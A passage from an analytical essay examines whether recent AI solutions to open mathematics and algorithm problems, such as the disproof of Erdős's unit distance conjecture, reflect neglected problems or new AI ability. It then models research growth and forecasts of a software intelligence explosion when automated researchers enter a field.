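A census of recent papers is consistent with his view. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 that disclosed substantive use of AI. It found 717 records of named open problems, 510 of them claimed as fully resolved. Only 329 records had a known year of origin, and 237 of these problems dated from 2000 or later, so they had had less time to attract attention. The census can't provide a success rate because people rarely write papers about failed attempts.

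Bloom names problems #90, #146 and #183 as exceptions to his judgment. All three were famous in their fields and had attracted many papers and partial results. The best documented is #90, the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

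In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for a fixed ε above zero. In a simplified version of the proof, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value is enough to disprove the conjecture. Erdős's grid uses one number system and gains pairs by allowing more and more primes. The model instead kept the set of primes fixed and used a sequence of increasingly complex number systems.

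In Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians discuss why people had missed this. Noga Alon believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Bloom suspects that most of them tried to prove the conjecture, because Erdős had always believed it. To find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to:

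- spend significant time on the problem;
- seriously try to disprove the conjecture;
- believe that extending Erdős's construction to other number systems was worth the time;
- know enough of a specialised branch of number theory to see that existing results could complete the argument.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if somebody had asked them a month earlier to look for one. She adds that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. In her account, many researchers worked on the problem, but too few had the right knowledge and were looking for a counterexample.

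Jacob Tsimerman's experience is evidence against her view, because it shows that the right direction was difficult as well as neglected. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems and made no progress. He considered using increasingly complex systems but found the approach intimidating, since it often fails. Will Sawin explains that the most natural calculation gives the same bound for every number system, so it gives no reason to expect that a sequence of them would help.

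This problem would count as well studied if we sorted problems only by total effort, but little of that effort went into disproving the conjecture. Similarly, decades of work on matrix multiplication concentrated on one technique.

### Results on algorithms

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, repeatedly modifies programs and keeps those that score best. In 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. Researchers had known about this problem for over half a century, so neglect probably doesn't explain why the improvement took so long. Bubeck and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve focuses on search problems with a clear score that can be improved step by step. On such problems, it mostly adds automated search on a scale that people could not match by hand.

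In August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs for all ten. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Shurui Liu, 2026) reports that researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work. If so, specialists were already close to some of the answers, and those results are not evidence that the problems had been neglected.

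OpenAI's October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified when they appeared. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. A checking system that Shurui Liu helped to develop found mistakes in each of 11 preprints. Reporting the number of attempts is better than announcing only successes, but without a record of how much human work each problem had received, nobody can tell whether the neglected ones were solved more often.

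The amount of earlier human work is clearer for two algorithmic results from 2026. OpenAI's bound of 2.25 for matrix multiplication followed decades of steady research. Satisfiability has also been a central problem for decades, but the algorithms announced in October would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis if they hold up. People who accept the hypothesis have little reason to look for such algorithms, though sceptics such as Ryan Williams did have one.

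The newest claims concern even more famous problems. Shurui Liu reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Its Lean version reportedly has about 17 million lines. If the proof holds, it will be hard to attribute the success to neglect.

We can't estimate AI's success rate on algorithmic problems from these cases, because companies choose which problems to attempt and which results to publish. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Mathematicians also use AI more in some fields than in others. Jin and colleagues found substantive AI use in 11.7% of combinatorics papers but only 1.9% of those in numerical analysis, which develops algorithms for scientific computing. A shortage of AI results in a field may therefore mean that few people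 have tried using AI there.

### New attention or new ability

An AI system may solve a problem because the problem had lacked attention, or because the system has an ability that earlier solvers lacked. Success rates from different studies can't separate these causes, because the studies differ in both the systems and the problems they used.

| Study | System | Problems | New results | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
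| Feng and colleagues | Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 listed as open | 5, three of them partial | 0.7% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | Formal search agent, 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| Zámečník and colleagues | Bolzano with GPT-5.5, 2026 | 420 from STOC 2026 papers | 4 confirmed | 1.0% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 68 chosen for difficulty | 2 | 2.9% |

The hardest problems had the highest raw success rate, the opposite of what the attention explanation predicts. A more likely reason for the difference is that Astra was a stronger system than those in the earlier sweeps. The studies also used different budgets and standards of proof, and two successes are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

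The benchmark gives more direct evidence of the role of ability. Astra solved #74 and #126 in all ten attempts, for less than $300 each time. The other four models each had one attempt at each conjecture with a $300 budget, and all eight attempts failed. All five models gave the problems a similar amount of attention, so differences in ability must explain most of the gap. Part of the gap may come from skill at writing Lean, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to formalise it.

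AI systems also differ from people in ability. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, notes that AI has an encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics and has much less need to ration its time. If a solution depends on combining fields that no single specialist knows well, hiring more specialists of the same kind might not have produced it.

One way to judge whether people could have found a solution is to count the hints they would have needed. Under a measure that Gowers has discussed with his research group, a proof has a difficulty of roughly 2^k + t if an expert needs k bits of hints and then time t to reconstruct it. The 2^k term is there because an expert without hints could try every sequence of k bits. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which takes only one bit, though a surprising hint should count for more. A later hint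 would be to try a sequence of increasingly complex number systems. Gowers thinks the full list of hints would be fairly short.

The longer the list, the more it suggests new ability rather than lost or misdirected attention. But this measure can be used only after somebody has found a proof, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a completed proof obvious.

### A matched comparison

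A better test would give one model the same budget on pairs of problems that look equally difficult but have received very different amounts of human work. The model's ability would be the same throughout, so it could not by itself explain a difference in success. Such a study would need five precautions:

1. Take both problems in a pair from the same field, so that the model knows the relevant methods about equally well.
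2. Ask specialists to rate the difficulty without telling them a problem's history. People tend to rate a problem as harder when they know that others have failed to solve it, which would mix difficulty with prior effort.
3. Measure prior effort separately, using the number of papers and authors, and note whether people tried to prove the conjecture or disprove it.
4. Search for old solutions and correct ambiguous wording before the model starts. Both problems affected many of Aletheia's answers.
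5. Make the same number of attempts at every problem, publish all the results and count distinct arguments separately from repeated ones.

If the model solved a larger share of the neglected problems, that would suggest that people had already found many of the findable solutions in the well-studied group. More attention would then probably have helped the neglected group too. If it solved the same share of both groups, past effort would seem to have made little difference to what remained, and more effort might not have helped. But the model may have learned from partial results on the well-studied problems, which would raise its success rate there and hide an effect of neglect.

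The study would have to be large, because success is rare. It would need about 195 problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 3% and 10%. At $300 per attempt, trying each of the 390 problems once would cost about $117,000, roughly half of what Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts with Astra cost. Finding 195 well-studied problems may be harder than paying for the attempts, since Bloom's selection contains only 68 conjectures.

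Parts of this design already exist. *h1* describes repeated runs of three models on the same six Erdős problems, with a limit of $300 per attempt. Keeping the problems and budget the same isolates differences in ability, but it can't measure the effect of prior human effort. Another project, First Proof, uses research questions that its contributors have solved but not published. In its second round, at least one AI system received a passing grade on seven of ten problems. Because the human proofs have known lengths, such problems could help calibrate the difficulty ratings.

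For algorithms, a first comparison of neglected and well-studied problems might not require new AI attempts. Zámečník and colleagues' sweep included 900 questions from earlier papers at three leading theory conferences, STOC, FOCS and SODA, and they estimate that their system solved about 40. Researchers could count how many later papers worked on each question, compare questions of similar age, and check whether the system solved the neglected ones more often. With only 40 solutions, the comparison could detect only a large difference, and experts would first have to confirm which solutions are correct.

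## What each explanation predicts if automated researchers enter a field

A single round of AI attempts shows which problems a system can solve today, but not how a field would develop if automated researchers joined it permanently. The growth equation allows a rough forecast. Suppose a field improves by 5% a year, and its research effort suddenly rises 100-fold and stays there.

### A hundredfold rise in effort

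With the λ of 0.392 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish, 100 times the effort multiplies the growth rate by 100^0.392, or about 6, so growth jumps from 5% to about 30% a year. If performance starts at 1, then after t years it is

**A = (1 + 0.304 · β · t)^(1/β)**

The table compares a field with plentiful ideas, one with rising difficulty, and one with a hard limit at 1.5 times its starting performance. The first row shows the same field without the extra effort.

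| Version | β | Performance after one year | Performance after five years | Growth rate after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | 0.476 | 1.05 | 1.27 | 4.5% |
| Plentiful ideas | 0.1 | 1.35 | 4.1 | 26% |
| Rising difficulty | 0.476 | 1.33 | 3.1 | 18% |
| Hard limit at 1.5 | 0.476 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 0% |

The attention explanation, in its most optimistic form, predicts the second row. The exhaustion explanation predicts the third or fourth.

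Growth jumps to 30% in all three versions with extra effort because β has no effect until performance rises. The starting rate of 5% already reflects whatever made the field difficult in the past. An early burst therefore shows that more effort helps and that some room for improvement remained, but not that ideas are plentiful. After one year, the field with plentiful ideas and the field with rising difficulty differ by less than 2%, which few benchmarks could detect.

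The two explanations differ in how quickly growth later slows. Under rising difficulty, growth falls to half its new rate after about 7 years, when performance has risen 4.3-fold. With plentiful ideas, this halving takes 33 years, by which time performance has risen about 1,000-fold. Plotting the growth rate against the performance gained, as well as the date, makes it easier to compare fields that received different amounts of effort.

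A field can still make large gains while its ideas are getting harder to find. With β at 0.476, growth returns to 5% a year only about 35 years after the jump, when performance has risen about 44-fold. A funder who assumed that harder-to-find ideas made more effort a waste would miss that improvement.

The field with a hard limit stops improving after about a year and a half. Its curve would look the same if one technique stopped producing gains at 1.5 while better techniques remained undiscovered.

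Progress may also slow well before a limit. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research organisation Epoch AI, multiplies the growth rate by the share of the distance to the limit that remains, measured on a logarithmic scale, so progress runs at half speed at the halfway point. With this rule and a β of 0.1, the invented field reaches 1.24 after one year and 1.48 after five. An analyst who didn't know about the limit could mistake this early slowing for a very high β. Real algorithms can also reach a limit abruptly, as the maximum subarray problem did after three improvements.

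Automated researchers will probably arrive more gradually than in this example. If effort doubled every year until it reached 100 times its starting level, growth under rising difficulty would increase without a sudden burst. It would peak at about 21% a year instead of 30%, because the field would already have used up some of its easier improvements.

The forecast works better for solvers and chess engines than for single textbook problems. An algorithm family that improves once in twenty years has no measurable yearly growth rate, so an analyst would have to track many such families together.

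### Duplication among automated researchers

The size of the jump depends on λ, which is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. In the next table, β stays at 0.476 and effort again rises 100-fold.

| λ | Growth rate just after the jump | Performance after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500% | 215 |
| 0.6 | 79% | 9.3 |
| 0.392 | 30% | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 1.7 |
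| 0 | 5% | 1.27 |

Copies of one AI model may duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they have the same training and often find the same arguments, as they did in repeated attempts on the Erdős problems. If λ for automated researchers is 0.2, matching the sixfold jump in growth would take more than 8,000 times the original effort. Using different models and sharing a record of failed attempts might raise λ, but nobody can infer its value from the number of copies running.

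The Stockfish estimate is too uncertain for a precise forecast. Two standard errors either side of 0.392 give a jump to anywhere between 15% and 63% a year. The number of Stockfish tests also grew only about tenfold in the data. Applying the estimate to a 100-fold increase therefore assumes that duplication gets no worse beyond that range.

Faster researchers avoid some of this duplication. One researcher working ten times as fast can build each step on the last, whereas ten researchers working side by side may all take the same step. Suppose the 100-fold increase consists of ten times as many researchers, each working ten times as fast. If only the added researchers duplicate each other's work, growth rises about 25-fold, to 123% a year. That is four times the increase from having 100 times as many researchers at the old speed, but it assumes that the faster researchers never have to wait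 for anything else.

### What the equation leaves out

**Computing power for experiments.** A change to a solver needs test runs, though a proof about worst-case running time may need no experiments. Stockfish is an extreme case because Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the tests. Running 100 times as many tests of the same length takes about 100 times as much computing, however many AI programmers propose changes.

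Suppose instead that research input depends equally on researchers and computing, as the square root of their product. With computing fixed, 100 times as many researchers raise research input only tenfold, and growth rises to 12% a year rather than 30%. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of computing and there is no spare computing, growth stays at 5%.

For AI research, the evidence is divided between these possibilities. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more thinking can replace missing computing power. In its main model, the two replace each other easily. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, σ is close to zero, so extra researchers achieve little without extra computing power. The limited data on computing and wages don't settle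 which model is better.

**Work that only people can do.** Automated researchers may handle most of a project but leave some tasks to people, such as choosing problems or judging proofs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research such a field can do even with unlimited computing:

**maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))**

L is the amount of human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ here measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, on a scale from 0 to 1. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, capacity can rise at most tenfold when σ is close to zero and at most 100-fold when σ is 0.5. A company could therefore run millions of automated researchers without increasing a field's effective effort 100-fold.

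**Checking and absorbing results.** Suppose a field used to produce 10 candidate results a year and now produces 60, but specialists can check only 20. Accepted progress only doubles, and after three years 120 results are waiting. Someone who saw only the accepted results would think the field had few ideas left. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay separately from the growing difficulty of improvements. More reviewers or better proof-checking software can shorten the queue, but they can't fix a shortage of ideas.

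Crowding may add to the delay, since researchers in large fields tend to concentrate on work that is already famous. Automated researchers might reduce this problem because they can read far more papers than people can, but they could also produce papers faster than anyone can use them.

**New techniques.** The equation treats β as fixed, but a new method can lower it or make early, easy improvements available again. Suppose the field with rising difficulty finds such a method after five years, and growth returns to 30%. After ten years its performance is 9.9 times the starting level, compared with 6.6 times without the discovery. Stockfish made a jump of this general kind when it adopted a neural network in 2020. Erdil and colleagues' model allowed for sudden jumps, but jumps as large as Stockfish's were uncommon in its simulated histories, so a forecast based on past averages could easily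 miss the next one.

If automated researchers only refine existing methods, the extra effort could exhaust a technique sooner and cause a second stall. If they also invent new methods, the β estimated from human research may be too high.

### When progress creates more researchers

In the invented field, better algorithms, such as a faster method for the travelling salesman problem, don't produce more people or AI systems to do research. AI software is different because an improvement may let the same computers run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.

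If research effort grows in proportion to performance, the growth equation becomes

**growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ − β)**

Progress then speeds up if λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1. With the Stockfish values, r is below 1, and each doubling of performance slows progress by about 6%.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the two outcomes with an AI system that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts 1.5 months, and progress keeps accelerating as long as difficulty rises at that rate. Improvements get harder in both cases, but difficulty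 grows faster than the number of researchers only in the first.

Slowing progress can still be fast. In another of their examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but AI software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

#### Forethought's forecast

A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in AI progress that comes from better software, without more computing hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what happens after AI takes over all AI research. It assumes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, which increases labour 900-fold.

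With λ at 0.6 and equal weight on labour and computing, the 30-fold increase in numbers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and the 30-fold increase in speed multiplies that by 5.5, for a combined 15-fold speed-up. Other methods, including surveys of AI researchers, gave results from 5-fold to more than 400-fold, though the extremes assumed AI systems of different ability. The simulation uses speed-ups from 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold.

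Whether progress then accelerates depends on r. Forethought starts from Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer vision and adjusts it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| AI systems also improve after their main training | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
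| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains on larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up some of the remaining gains before 2030 | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This range spans the threshold of 1 between slowing and acceleration, and the adjustments change the estimate by more than its distance from that threshold. The starting estimate is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4.

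By the model's formula, each doubling of AI software makes progress only about 3.5% faster at the median r of 1.2, compared with 16% faster when r is 3.6 and 27% slower when r is 0.4. Most of the speed-up in the median case therefore comes from the initial jump in labour, as in the invented field, and not from AI improving itself.

Forethought also has to guess how much AI software can still improve. It estimates 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, meaning that better software could improve AI systems as much as multiplying training computing by between a million and ten million billion, even if the actual amount of computing stayed fixed. The first 2 to 6 orders of magnitude would make training as efficient as human learning. Another 4 to 10 would come from improvements on the brain, such as better learning material and fewer biological constraints. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective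 Physical Limits?*, an earlier note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), put the total at 9 to 17 and described that estimate as rough.

The comparison with the brain is much weaker evidence than a lower bound for an algorithm. It shows that people learn with less computing than AI systems seem to need, but the figure for the brain's computing power is an estimate, and most of the gains beyond the brain's efficiency are guesses. Forethought acknowledges that these gains would exceed any training-efficiency gain on record.

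The model lowers r by the same amount each time software doubles, until r reaches zero at the limit. Starting from a median of 1.2, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit. Forethought warns that returns could instead fall much sooner or stay high until close to the limit. Its simulations give about a 60% chance that software alone compresses more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers.

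#### Objections about computing and diminishing returns

Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, argues that estimates of r count gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers. He discusses an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations makes it more than 20,000 times as efficient.

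Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising as companies train larger models, even if nobody invents anything new. If computing were fixed, that source of progress would disappear, and automated researchers would have to find other improvements. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the largest figures come from extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks better training data explains much of the progress, and gains from data may depend less on scale.

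Several calculations of r, however, assume that software progress cuts the computing needed for a given result threefold each year. His best guess is about tenfold, which would raise r. On balance he expects computing to be a strong constraint, but he puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale. It is easier to predict how well a familiar design will scale than whether an untested one will scale at all, so the GPT-4 result is weak evidence about new techniques. Eth and Davidson themselves lower their range for r from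 about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed.

Others expect diminishing returns to take over early. Forethought notes that Erdil and Barnett doubt a software intelligence explosion would last more than one order of magnitude of progress.

Recent data suggest that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for this to happen, each extra point on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Its rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%. It also finds evidence that this figure has been rising, so the estimate doesn't rule out acceleration soon. The estimate relies partly on reports of how much AI helps engineers, who may work faster without making more discoveries.

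### From mature algorithms to AI software

Eth and Davidson also estimate r from older algorithms. The median algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's census improved by 28% a year for large inputs, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson call the assumptions questionable.

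The result depends heavily on input size. The 28% figure is for inputs of a billion items. For a thousand items, the census gives 6%, which implies an r of about 0.9, on the other side of the threshold. As in Ho's point about transformers, the benefit of a better method grows with the scale at which people use it.

Most programmers and computer science graduates also never try to improve a textbook algorithm, so their numbers are a poor measure of research effort. And a long-run average hides the recent slowdown. Only 7% of families improved in the 2010s, and at least half had probably reached their limits, so an r of 4 for the whole period is compatible with almost no returns in many families today.

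Fields that stalled because people left are poor precedents for AI software, since AI research has been gaining people quickly. Their history would become relevant only if AI research also lost its funding or its people.

Linear programming is a better warning, because its progress slowed after 2004 even though the number of authors was rising. But one field is a small sample, and linear programming solvers don't add to their own research workforce. Automated AI researchers might increase research effort much faster than it ever grew in linear programming.

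Rapid growth in effort can also hide rising difficulty. Erdil and colleagues' central estimate of β for computer vision is 0.985. At that value, if effort stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would take about twice as long as the last. If efficiency had been doubling every 9 months, a doubling would soon take 18 months, and the next would take three years. The 90% interval is 0.22 to 4.05, so the slowdown could be much milder or much more severe. Either way, fast progress in AI so far doesn't show that improvements have stayed easy to find.

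Hard limits are the explanation that applies least well to AI software. The lower bound for comparison sorting applies to one precisely defined task, and nobody has proved a comparable bound on the computing needed to train a capable AI system. The history of matrix multiplication may be more relevant, because progress there nearly stopped until a different technique succeeded. Progress in AI software could also stall for years while better techniques remain undiscovered.

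### What to record as automated effort arrives

Automated researchers allow a cleaner experiment than most past ones because they can easily be assigned to fields at random, which rarely happens with people. Companies will tend to send AI researchers to promising problems, which would again mix cause and effect. But a funder could list similar fields in advance and randomly choose which ones receive the extra computing.

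Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. For any field that automated researchers enter, the most useful observations would be:

- **Effort:** the number and speed of AI researchers, the computing spent on reasoning and on experiments, and the hours people contribute, each recorded separately.
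- **Performance:** the best result before the extra effort and at regular intervals afterwards, with old and new programs tested on the same hardware and problems.
- **Duplication:** all attempts, including failures, and the number of distinct ideas among them.
- **Delay:** the dates on which a system produced a result, someone checked it, and other researchers or programs first used it.
- **Techniques:** whether each improvement refined an existing method or introduced a new one, along with any new lower bounds or barrier results.
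- **Comparison fields:** the same records for similar fields that received no extra effort.
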